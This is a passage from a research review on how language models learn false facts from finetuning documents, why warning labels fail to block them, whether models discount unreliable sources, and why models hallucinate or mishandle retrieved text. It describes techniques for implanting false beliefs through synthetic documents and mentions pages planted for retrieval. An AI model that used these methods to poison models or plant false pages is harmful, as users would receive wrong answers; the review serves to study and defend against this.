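For each false claim, the researchers wrote a description of a world in which it was true. Another model turned the description into about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and revised them for consistency. The researchers then finetuned Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. A typical document was about 500 tokens long, so the documents supporting each claim totaled about 20 million tokens.

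They sorted the facts by plausibility:

- *Egregious* facts contradict basic knowledge, for example that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.
- *Subtle* facts are technical claims that sound reasonable, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Facts from *before the model's knowledge cutoff* are invented but conceivable events, for example that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
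- Facts from *after the cutoff* concern events too recent for the training text to contradict.

The researchers wanted to distinguish repeating a claim from believing it, which they defined in terms of measurable behaviour. First, they checked whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. For a model trained to say that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the task might be writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they checked whether the model maintained the claim when challenged, such as by an instruction to reason from first principles or a debate with another model. Third, they checked whether the model's internal signals for the claim resembled those for true statements.

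On most facts, the models passed the first two tests, using the claims in tasks several steps removed from the documents and often defending them in debate. Telling an ordinary model the false fact in its prompt also affected its work on related tasks, but the effect tended to disappear when the claim was challenged. Letting the trained models reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. One model considered the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still chose 450°F.

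Egregious falsehoods took hold less firmly. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In the strictest test of internal signals, the researchers searched for any linear pattern that separated the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They found one for most of the falsehoods, but not for any dated after the cutoff or for three of the five dated before it. The probability that the original model assigned to a false answer predicted fairly well how successfully training would implant it, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most measures.

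A false tennis result belongs with the plausible facts, since a win for the top seed contradicts no general knowledge.

These results also suggest a different reading of the Andoria experiment. Slocum and colleagues' documents stated their claims directly, yet the models used those claims in distantly related tasks. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, instead of 40,000 varied documents, answered direct questions just as well but did much worse on indirect ones. The direct text about Andoria consisted of a few sentence patterns filled in with names. The models may have learned so little they could use because this text lacked variety, rather than because it stated the facts directly.

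### Checks on the depth of belief

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a much larger gap between answers and decisions. They trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents gave the false answer 95.8–100% of the time. In a card game whose choices depended on the same facts, false choices rose by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points. Answers to direct questions can therefore greatly overstate how much a false claim affects a model's decisions.

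They also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Models could lose the posts' inflated number of arrests but retain the general connection between the fires and arson arrests, still generating the claim that people had been arrested for arson.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a tool that translates a model's intermediate states into words. They put a false fact in the prompt, followed by text that another model had written as if the fact were true. In the original model, and in models trained on documents about some other falsehood, words such as "false" and "wrong" tended to appear in the translations. These words were largely absent when the model had been trained on documents about the false fact in the prompt. This supports Slocum and colleagues' results with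 a different method. Training on documents about one false fact also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones unrelated to that fact.

Neither kind of test can rule out that a model is role-playing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a belief implanted this way may depend on context, and that establishing what such a model believes is no easier than for any other model. This matters less for factual errors than it might elsewhere, because the user gets the same wrong answer either way.

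### Documents that carried a notice that they were false

Slocum and colleagues then repeated the training with a warning at the top of every document. The short version said somebody had inserted a synthetic document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. A third said the text was a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

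The notices weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers showed the model these documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily found the notice and recognised that the contents were false.

The likely reason is that judging a document and training on it are different tasks. When someone asks the model whether a document is reliable, the notice is in the prompt and bears directly on the answer. During training, the model has to predict each next word, and if the document says to bake the cake at 450°F, the next word is "450" with or without a notice at the top. Training therefore makes "450" more likely after words about baking cakes. The model could in principle learn to expect "450" only below a notice, but almost nothing in the training text penalises it for giving the same number elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues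 leave open whether the model fails to register the notice during training or registers it and learns the contents anyway.

One variant did block the false claims. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) that set out the false story, said it was false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed this prompt for testing, the model returned to the true answers for every kind of fact. Conversations with only a notice that the story was false had not protected the plausible facts, and an instruction to pretend worked only partly when placed at the top of a document.

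Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction led training to change how the model plays a role rather than how it normally answers. A simpler possibility is that the model could already predict the false replies by copying from the false story in the system prompt, so training had little left to change. But copying is probably not the whole explanation, because the longer notice also summarised the story and still failed to protect plausible facts.

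The result probably applies only partly to rumours and denials. A newspaper that denies a rumour usually repeats it once and then gives the correct information, whereas these documents contained a brief warning followed by a long argument for the falsehood. A model also typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to learn a false claim, far more than most rumours about a tennis final would produce. Slocum and colleagues controlled the entire finetuning text, which someone publishing false pages on the web cannot do. The experiment does show that labelling a text as false may not prevent a model from learning its contents, even if the model can read and interpret the label correctly.

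### Do models learn to discount unreliable sources?

False statements would do less damage if models gave less weight to text from sources that had been wrong before. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) presents evidence that models can do this.

The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Each definition of an alias began with one of two random strings, which served as source names. In the first stage of finetuning, the training data also included separate questions and answers about the aliases, which always agreed with the first source's definitions and never with the second's. In the second stage, the data contained only new definitions from both sources, with no questions and answers to show which were correct.

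Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had come from the reliable source. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, so the first stage must have changed how much the model learned from each source. In another version, one source was mostly reliable and the other mostly unreliable. The model gave more weight to false definitions from the mostly reliable source than to true ones from the mostly unreliable source.

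The effect was small, though, and the unreliable source still had some influence. In the first stage, its false definitions made the model's answers slightly worse than no definitions did. The effect depended on details such as word order and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model unexpectedly did better on definitions from a source it had never seen than on those from the reliable one. They could not explain this, and they caution that all their data were artificial.

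Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their more realistic documents and found almost none. Attributing the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody made no clear difference to how strongly the model adopted them. Replacing technical language with everyday words made the model adopt them less on some tests, but it also changed the documents in other ways. The two studies may not conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model could predict the answers in its training text better by relying on one source and not the other. In Slocum and colleagues' finetuning, no other text contradicted the documents, so trusting them never made the model's predictions worse. The same is true of their notices.

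Models again treat claims differently when they read them in the prompt than when they train on them. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) put conflicting claims from different sources into the prompt, and models consistently preferred the more credible source.

Source labels in pretraining also help, mainly by separating useful text from junk. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), seven eighths of the training text was junk, which greatly reduced how much knowledge the models could store. Adding a marker to the useful text, much like putting "wikipedia.org" at the top of each Wikipedia page, recovered some of the loss. The marker distinguished text rich in facts from random text, not true facts from false ones. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests that models may learn to favour useful sources, or may just organise the text better, since topic labels worked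 about as well as source labels. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels sped up training but coarse ones made no noticeable difference.

Without labels, a model may still favour the truth if the errors disagree with one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The measure was

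share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(each possible wrong solution))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the text would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for the truth. When the errors all followed one false rule, the main experiments found no preference at any size, though one differently constructed rule was an exception. These results come from small models and mathematical problems, so they may not carry over to names and events. If they do, a model may show no preference for the truth in the finalist example, because wrong reports of a final can name only one other finalist and so all agree.

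Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a small experiment that bears on whether training stores a pairing or a statement. They replaced the two random strings with "is" and "is not", so that some definitions linked an alias to a person and others denied the link. When asked to name the person behind an alias, the model had learned more from the "is" statements. When asked about details such as the country where the person had lived, it showed no such advantage, as if "qwe is not Marie Curie" had taught it as much about Curie's life as "qwe is Marie Curie".

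## Models that know both facts and still choose the wrong person

Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and Edward Witten, a mathematical physicist, never has. A model that gets both facts right in separate questions should be able to tell which man never won the prize. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published by Hu, Tong and colleagues in July 2026, tested whether models can do this. Calderon and colleagues had found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. But in many of the errors in the 2026 paper, the models gave the relevant facts when asked and still chose the wrong person.

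### Pairs of similar scientists

The researchers collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, listing occupations, fields, awards and education. They removed the names, converted each profile into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and scored every pair:

score = similarity × *m* / (*m* + 7)

Here *m* is the number of attributes in the shorter profile, and 7 is the median across all scientists. The fraction rises from 0.5 for seven attributes to 0.75 for 21, which keeps out pairs that look alike only because their profiles are nearly empty. It also favours scientists with long lists of honours, so the test probably contains few obscure people. The researchers kept the top 2,958 of about 41 million pairs.

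Google's Gemini then wrote a description that broadly fits both scientists, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. For Einstein and Witten, the question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten. After filtering with ChatGPT and a final proofreading, 2,925 questions remained.

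Each model answered every question twice, once with only the two names and once with both full profiles in the prompt. In separate conversations, it answered two yes-or-no *probes* about the deciding fact: did Einstein receive the prize, and did Witten receive it? Search was off throughout.

| Model and thinking effort | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Both probes right | Errors when both probes right | Share of errors with both probes right |
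|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 0% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 0% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
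| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 87.0% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

With names only, the error rate ranged from 2.50% for Gemini at low effort to 37.23% for DeepSeek without reasoning. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Gemini's lead deserves little weight because Gemini wrote the questions.

With the profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings. The published examples all depend on something the person did *not* do, and the question keeps its "never" when the profiles are included. The models can therefore apply a negative condition when the prompt supplies the facts, which rules out the simple explanation that they ignore negation, as earlier models often did with the word "not".

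The researchers also wrote questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, 500 for each. GPT-5.2 got 11.4% of these wrong, about the same as for scientists, but the paper does not break these errors down by probe results.

### One row of the table

Claude at low effort made 699 errors on the 2,925 questions. They divide as follows:

| Probes right | Questions | Wrong choices | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
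| Both | 2,233 | 424 | 19.0% |
| One | 667 | 266 | 39.9% |
| Neither | 25 | 9 | 36.0% |

Of the 699 errors, 424 (60.7%) came on questions where Claude had both facts right. Its error rate on these questions was about half its rate on questions where it missed a fact, but they were so numerous that they still accounted for most of the errors. Gemini's share was higher, at 78–80%, because it nearly always had both facts right. Its error rate on those questions was only 2–3%, so the high share does not mean that Gemini is especially bad at using what it knows.

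The bottom row is odd because Claude chose correctly on 16 of the 25 questions where it had both facts backwards. If it believed that Witten had won the prize and Einstein had not, it should choose Einstein every time. The probes may therefore be a noisy measure of what a model has available when it chooses.

A yes-or-no probe is also easy to guess. Suppose that on each of the 667 questions with one probe right, Claude knew one fact and guessed the other at random. About as many guesses would have been right as wrong, so about 667 questions would be in the top row, with both probes right, by luck. If Claude made errors on these as often as on the questions with one probe right, they would account for 266 of the 424 errors in the top row. The remaining 158 errors, on 1,566 questions, would give an error rate of 10% instead of 19%.

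This correction is probably too large. For Claude at high effort, it predicts 107 errors from lucky guesses, but only 66 errors occurred in the top row. Gemini missed so few probes that lucky guesses hardly affect its results, and the correction would lower its error rate at low effort only from 2.0% to 1.5%. Some models seem to choose the wrong person despite knowing both facts, though perhaps less often than the raw figures indicate.

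The probes also don't test the rest of the description. In one example on Hu and colleagues' project page, the model must choose between Einstein and Ahmed Zewail as the physicist who never won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Zewail won that prize in 1999, so the answer is Einstein. But the description also mentions the Great Immigrants Award, which dates from 2006, and Einstein died in 1955. A model could choose Zewail because of these dates, even if it answers both probes correctly. Profiles that list the award would remove the conflict, so even though the errors disappeared when the models were given profiles, this doesn't prove that the models had trouble only with the deciding fact. Supplying only the two deciding facts would test this more directly.

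All eight settings missed the same ten questions, far more than independent errors would produce. In one, the answer was Jennifer Doudna and the models chose Frances Arnold, another Nobel laureate in chemistry. In another, they chose the politician and physicist François Arago over Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Hu and colleagues interpret these as cases where different models share a misleading association. Flawed descriptions could also have misled every model.

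### What thinking changes

Many 2026 models can generate text, usually called thinking or reasoning, before they answer. Generating more of this text cut Claude's errors from 699 to 182 and DeepSeek's from 1,089 to 309, but GPT-5.2's only from 344 to 300.

Part of Claude's gain came from better recall, as the share of questions with both probes right rose from 76% to 86%. But its error rate on those questions fell much further, from 19.0% to 2.6%. Thinking seems to have mainly helped Claude use facts it could already recall. The instructions on the project page forbid any reasoning in the answer, so a model that does little thinking beforehand has to choose a name without working through the two candidates.

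*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that thinking can also help models with simple facts that need no working through. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, still raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, apparently because it gave the model more computation before it answered. On that test, the benefit grew with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then shrank. Real thinking helped more, because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer. But when the model invented some of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

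More thinking might therefore cause some errors as well as prevent others. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 92 errors at high effort and 73 at low effort, but a difference of 19 questions out of 2,925 could easily be chance, and Gemini had little room to improve.

The models' own confidence was only a limited indicator of error. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.2 at high effort averaged 91 on its right answers and 81 on its wrong ones. DeepSeek without reasoning averaged 85 on both. Hu and colleagues also tested six methods of detecting errors without outside evidence, using answers from a small Llama model. The methods scored between 0.53 and 0.66 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles scored 0.99.

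### A theory of competing associations

Hu and colleagues explain the errors as a competition between two paths from the question to an answer. Each path consists of a *key*, the feature of the question that the model picks up, and a *task*, the relation it then retrieves. Another of their questions describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, with Enrico Fermi and Einstein as the options. The shortcut runs from "special relativity" to Einstein, while the correct path runs from "did not formulate" to Fermi.

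Each path starts with a weight equal to its frequency in the training text: how common the key is, multiplied by how often the task appears with that key. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of the wrong answer, if each path reliably leads to its own answer:

odds of wrong answer = (frequency of shortcut / frequency of correct path) × (fit of the question to the shortcut / fit to the correct path)

If the shortcut is 20 times as frequent as the correct path, but the question fits the correct path 100 times as well, the odds of an error are 20 to 100, and the model errs about 17% of the time. If the question fits both paths equally well, the odds are 20 to 1, and the model errs about 95% of the time.

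The paper's main theorem assumes the second case, that is, once the question has evoked the two candidates, nothing in its wording favors either one. The second ratio is then always 1, so the model follows the more frequent path. Because the paper defines the shortcut as the more frequent path, the theorem nearly restates its assumptions. It also implies that the model would give the same name whether the question asked for the man who won the Nobel Prize or the man who didn't.

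The models chose the wrong person on 2.5–37% of the questions. If frequency alone decided, they should be wrong nearly every time, because the wrong candidate in the published examples is the one who has the prize or the post, and people write far more about prizes that somebody won than about prizes they didn't win. The wording of the questions must therefore usually shift the balance towards the right person.

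Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption suits candidates who rarely appear together in the training text, because a model trained on many passages that mention both people may have learned to tell them apart. But they chose their pairs for similarity, and physicists with the same honours probably appear together in many lists, histories and prize announcements. Nobody has counted how often these pairs appear together.

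An appendix relaxes the assumption. If the wording can raise or lower the weight of each path by a factor of at most *B*, the shortcut is certain to outweigh the correct path only when it is more than *B*² times as frequent, which is nine times for a *B* of 3 and a hundred times for a *B* of 10. The theory does not give a value for *B*, so it shows how a frequent association could outweigh the correct path but cannot predict when this will happen.

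### The fame test

If frequent associations mislead the models, they may simply prefer the famous name. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame by averaging three normalised measures: the length of the person's Wikipedia page, its number of external links, and its views from 2020 to 2025. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions.

| Model and thinking effort | Errors when wrong candidate is not more famous | Errors when wrong candidate is more famous | Share of errors that went to the more famous person |
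|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 34.2% | 17.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 8.8% | 4.6% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 41.3% | 34.7% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 13.2% | 8.9% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 3.5% | 1.8% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 4.2% | 2.5% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 15.4% | 9.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 13.5% | 8.2% | 49.0% |

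In all eight settings, the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. If fame had no effect, they would have chosen the more famous person in about 61% of their errors, but they did so in 45–57%. Questions with at least one scientist in the top 1% for fame were also easier. GPT-5.2 at high effort got 5.1% of these wrong, compared with 10.9% of the others.

This is strong evidence against the idea that models pick whichever name they have seen most. It is weaker evidence that they have no preference for famous people, because they also know more about them. To rule out Einstein, a model has to know that he won the Nobel Prize, which is one of the best-known facts about any scientist. A less famous wrong candidate may have won a prize that the model has rarely seen mentioned. This difference in knowledge could hide a preference for the more famous name.

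The probe results offer some support for this explanation. When a model missed only one probe, it erred more often if the missed fact was the one that would have ruled out the wrong candidate. For GPT-5.2 at high effort, the error rate was 46% when it missed that fact and 32% when it missed the other. The pattern held in all eight settings, though the gap for Claude at high effort was under two points.

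Another of the paper's checks partly separates the two effects. A model that gets only one of the two probes right has answered either that both scientists won the prize or that neither did. Those answers don't favor either scientist, so a preference for fame should show up in the model's choice. On these questions the models chose the more famous scientist 45–50% of the time, which gives no sign of such a preference. Older models, in contrast, often named the more popular city when they confused basketball players' birthplaces. The paper does not report a comparison limited to questions with both probes right, which would complete the test.

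### From fame to particular relations

Hu and colleagues reject fame as the explanation and conclude that the models follow associations tied to particular relations, such as the link between a scientist and a prize, a university or an office. If so, a model would wrongly answer "Einstein" to a question that mentions relativity because he is linked to relativity, not because he is famous.

The frequency explanation remains an inference. The developers of all four systems keep their training text private, so the researchers could not measure how often, for example, Einstein appears with relativity or Witten with the Gibbs Lecture. They state that they cannot identify an imbalance in training frequency as the only cause of any error. They reached their conclusion mostly by ruling out other explanations, and several remain, including that the models guessed the probe answers correctly and that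 some descriptions fit the wrong person better.

Two experiments could test the idea more directly. Researchers could put the same questions to a model with public training text, such as OLMo, and check whether errors rise with the number of documents that link the wrong candidate to the relation in the question. They could also reverse each question to ask who did win the prize. The misleading association would then point to the right answer, so errors should largely disappear if the association is causing them.

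Hu and colleagues' published questions also differ from the one about the tennis final because they ask for the person to whom the relation does *not* apply. This makes them closer to the request for authors who were nominated for a Nobel Prize but never won it. The tennis question asks for the person to whom the relation does apply, the winner, while co-occurrence favours the loser.

### The same fact in different words

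Earlier work also found errors on facts that a model could supply when prompted differently. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-chat for the same fact in up to four wordings. The model correctly completed a sentence about the expertise of the 17th-century scholar Isaac Barrow with "mathematics", but when asked for his professional field, it replied that this was not clear from the information provided.

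The researchers found little connection between these errors and popularity, which they measured by visits to Wikipedia pages. In about 200 sampled errors, the mix of wrong names, expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant answers was much the same at every level of popularity. But the sample contains about 50 errors from each level, so it can't show whether errors are more frequent for obscure subjects. The researchers tested that separately by analyzing accuracy across the wordings, but they describe a weak correlation between obscurity and errors in the main text and no significant relation in the appendix. The study therefore provides only modest support for the fame test, and it covers one small model.

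Jiang and colleagues translated the model's intermediate states into words, layer by layer. On average across relations, the right word ranked first at some layer in 78% of cases where the model answered correctly and 31% of cases where it failed. In most failures, then, the prompt's wording never brought the right word to first place. In some others, the right word rose but later layers suppressed it.

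The errors that Hu and colleagues report could arise in two ways. A model may recall that Einstein won the prize, but another association may outweigh that fact, as their theory supposes. Or the model may not recall the prize at all while it reads a long description of two similar men. In both cases, it could still answer a separate probe correctly. Wording seems to matter less on average in newer models, since Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between two phrasings across 13 models. However, asking a model to compare two people changes much more than the phrasing.

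Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a general test that classifies a model's errors by rewording the question. If any rewording produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. About ten rewordings are usually enough to classify an error. More rewordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but not the reverse. They also caution that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model has stored a fact. Their test would not work on Hu and colleagues' questions, because a model that guessed between two names would be right at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) sets a stricter standard, counting a fact as known only if the model consistently gives the right answer across repeated attempts.

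### Everyday choices and newer models

Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 questions whose prompts contain the deciding condition. Their motivating example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Gemini got 3.6% of the questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek without reasoning 36.4%. These errors do not depend on recalling a fact about a person, so models can neglect a condition for other reasons too.

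All four developers have since released newer models, but the only result for these models on the scientist questions is one chat screenshot, which is not enough to estimate an error rate. The screenshot, on Hu and colleagues' project page, shows OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant choosing Einstein over Fermi as the physicist who did not formulate special relativity.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 everyday requests that were impossible to carry out as stated, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, spotting the problem and declining to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5, 41.2% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers kept only requests that a strong model had already failed, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures.

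For four of the models, Wu and colleagues then returned to cases where the model had noticed the problem but complied anyway. When they asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, more than 90% of the answers were correct. This is not very surprising, because the models had already shown that they recognised the problem, but it confirms that a model can include the deciding fact in its answer and still act against it.

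## When the retrieved text and the model's memory disagree

A chatbot that can search the web doesn't have to remember who won the final. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models made almost no errors on questions they had often got wrong from memory. But the researchers chose those profiles, whereas a search engine may return pages that are irrelevant, contradict each other or contradict what the model learned in training. A *knowledge conflict* is a disagreement between the model's parametric knowledge and the text in the prompt, or between texts in the prompt.

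A common name can lead to errors at several points. If the system doesn't search, the model may supply the name from memory. If the system does search, pages that repeat the words of the question may rank above the page that answers it. If several retrieved pages repeat a name or claim, the model may choose it over one that appears only once.

### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, edited passages to test how strongly models rely on memory. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, they changed the passage to say that the country had declared war on Taiwan. The model still answered "Germany".

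They used T5, an older Google model, which they had trained to answer questions with one retrieved passage each. They kept only questions that it answered correctly with the original passage, swapped the answer for another of the same type, such as one person for another, and calculated

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio leaves out the other 30 answers, although most of them are wrong too.

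After training on Natural Questions, the model gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. After training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, it did so up to 75% of the time. The ratio also grew with model size. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, it rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Models relied more on memory when the passages they were trained with were less relevant, which makes sense because a model loses little accuracy by ignoring passages that seldom contain the answer.

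On questions close to the training data, the model was also more likely to accept the replacement answer when it was a popular person than when it was an obscure one. This works against player A, the little-known winner, whose name has to replace a famous one.

However, most of this memory came from the question-and-answer training. On Natural Questions items whose answers had not appeared in that training, the ratio was only 1.5%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about names that a model has often seen only in ordinary text. Some edited passages were also awkward. Human graders found the intended answer in 82% of the edited passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

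Adding edited passages to the training data cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6% and raised accuracy on unedited questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%. Giving the model more passages also seems to help. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reported ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for a model trained to read many passages at once. But a model that has learned to answer from the prompt will also answer from a false page, including one that somebody planted for it to retrieve.

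### When a search helps and when it hurts

Longpre and colleagues always supplied a passage about the right subject. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues instead searched Wikipedia and gave each model only the highest-ranked paragraph, but the search often failed. Their question set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions built from database facts, such as who directed a film. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

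The table shows the results for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 given paragraphs from a retriever called Contriever. The figures in brackets are the share of paragraphs that contained the right answer.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| **Right from memory** | 24% of questions (83%) | 10% of questions (14%) |
| **Wrong from memory** | 17% of questions (88%) | 49% of questions (11%) |

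The search corrected 17% of the answers and made another 10% wrong, for a net gain of seven points. Based on the bracketed figures, accuracy rose from about 51% to 84% when the paragraph contained the answer and fell from about 22% to 10% when it did not. A paragraph without the answer was therefore worse than none, even though the researchers had usually not planted a competing claim in it.

Retrieval helped mostly on obscure subjects. GPT-Neo, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters, used passages retrieved by Contriever to beat unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions. On popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better from memory.

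Mallen and colleagues turned this into a rule to search if the subject's page views are below a threshold and otherwise rely on the model. They chose a separate threshold for each relation, using held-out questions. The best version scored 46.5%, which was 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. It used Contriever for obscure subjects and had GPT-3 write its own background passage for popular ones. With BM25, the search method that Kandpal and colleagues used, GPT-3 needed to search for only 40% of the questions, and the rule cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half. Small models gained little because they nearly always needed the search.

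A better rule for choosing between GPT-3's memory and Contriever's paragraph could have scored up to 51%, the sum of the three cells in which at least one was right.

The page-view rule can fail in the tennis final example. The subject of the question is the tournament, and if the tournament is famous, the rule skips the search. The model then answers from memory, where B's name may dominate. The rule works when popular subjects have well-known facts, but a famous tournament can have an obscure winner. Kandpal and colleagues' count of documents that mention both the tournament and A would be a better guide, but the software would need the answer before it could count them.

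### Which pages the search finds

Contriever is a *dense retriever*. It converts the question and each document into a list of numbers and ranks the documents by how closely their lists match the question's. It can find a passage that uses different words from the question, but because each document gets only one list, that list may not reflect a single important sentence.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of documents to test which features raise a document's retrieval score. They found that retrievers gave higher scores to short documents, documents that exactly matched wording in the question, and documents with relevant material near the beginning. Repeating the name of the question's subject also raised scores, but by less.

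The researchers then combined these biases in pairs of documents. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the game's title and mentioned its mixed reviews but did not name the publisher. The other named Ubisoft as the publisher, among sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, the eight retrievers preferred the document with the answer only 0.4–8.0% of the time. A version of Contriever with the same kind of extra training as the one Mallen and colleagues used did so 0.8% of the time.

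This test is deliberately hard. Few real pages mention a video game's publisher among facts about Nigeria, and commercial search engines also use signals such as links and dates. In an easier comparison, where the two documents differed only in whether the first sentence contained the answer, the best retrievers tended to prefer the one whose first sentence contained it. The hard test shows that retrievers can rank a page highly because it is about the right subject, even when it doesn't answer the question.

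GPT-4o was right 93.6% of the time when it was given the document that contained the answer. With the document that only repeated the subject's name, it did about as well as with no document, or slightly worse, because it sometimes replied that the document lacked the information.

In the finalist example, the question names only the tournament, so using that name helps a page rank. A short preview that opens with the tournament and mentions it in every paragraph should therefore rank well. B's biography probably should not, because it is long and covers a whole career. A match report that begins "A won the tournament on Sunday" has the same advantages as the preview, but one that opens with the weather and gives the result in the sixth paragraph may rank below the preview. B's fame has a less direct effect, by leading people to write more previews.

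### Familiar names and persuasive text

If the match report does reach the model, its effect on the answer may depend on what the model already associates with the names in the question. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures of this in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*.

The *persuasion score* belongs to a piece of text. It measures how far the model's answer probabilities with that text differ from its average probabilities across many texts:

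persuasion = Σ *p*(answer | text, question) × ln [*p*(answer | text, question) / *p*(answer | question)]

The sum runs over all possible answers. A score of zero means the text leaves the probabilities at their average. The *susceptibility score* of a question about a particular entity is the average persuasion score of all the texts. A high susceptibility score means the answer depends heavily on what the prompt contains.

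As an example with invented probabilities, suppose there are two equally likely texts, one stating that A won and the other that B won, and these are the only possible answers. For an unfamiliar tournament, the model might give A a probability of 0.9 after the first text and 0.1 after the second. A's average probability is then 0.5, and each text has a persuasion score of 0.37, so the susceptibility is also 0.37. For a familiar tournament that the model strongly links with B, A might get 0.3 after the first text and 0.1 after the second. The persuasion scores are then about 0.03 and 0.04, and the susceptibility is about 0.03. The maximum susceptibility with two possible answers is ln 2, or about 0.69.

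Du and colleagues calculated the scores for 122 relations, each with 50 real entities and 50 invented by GPT-4. They used Pythia models, whose training text is public. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations on open questions and for 61 on yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size.

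They also counted how often each entity appeared within 50 words of its correct answer in the training text. More frequent pairs tended to be less susceptible, but the rank correlation was only −0.23. Very frequent pairs seldom had high susceptibility scores, while rare pairs could have high or low ones.

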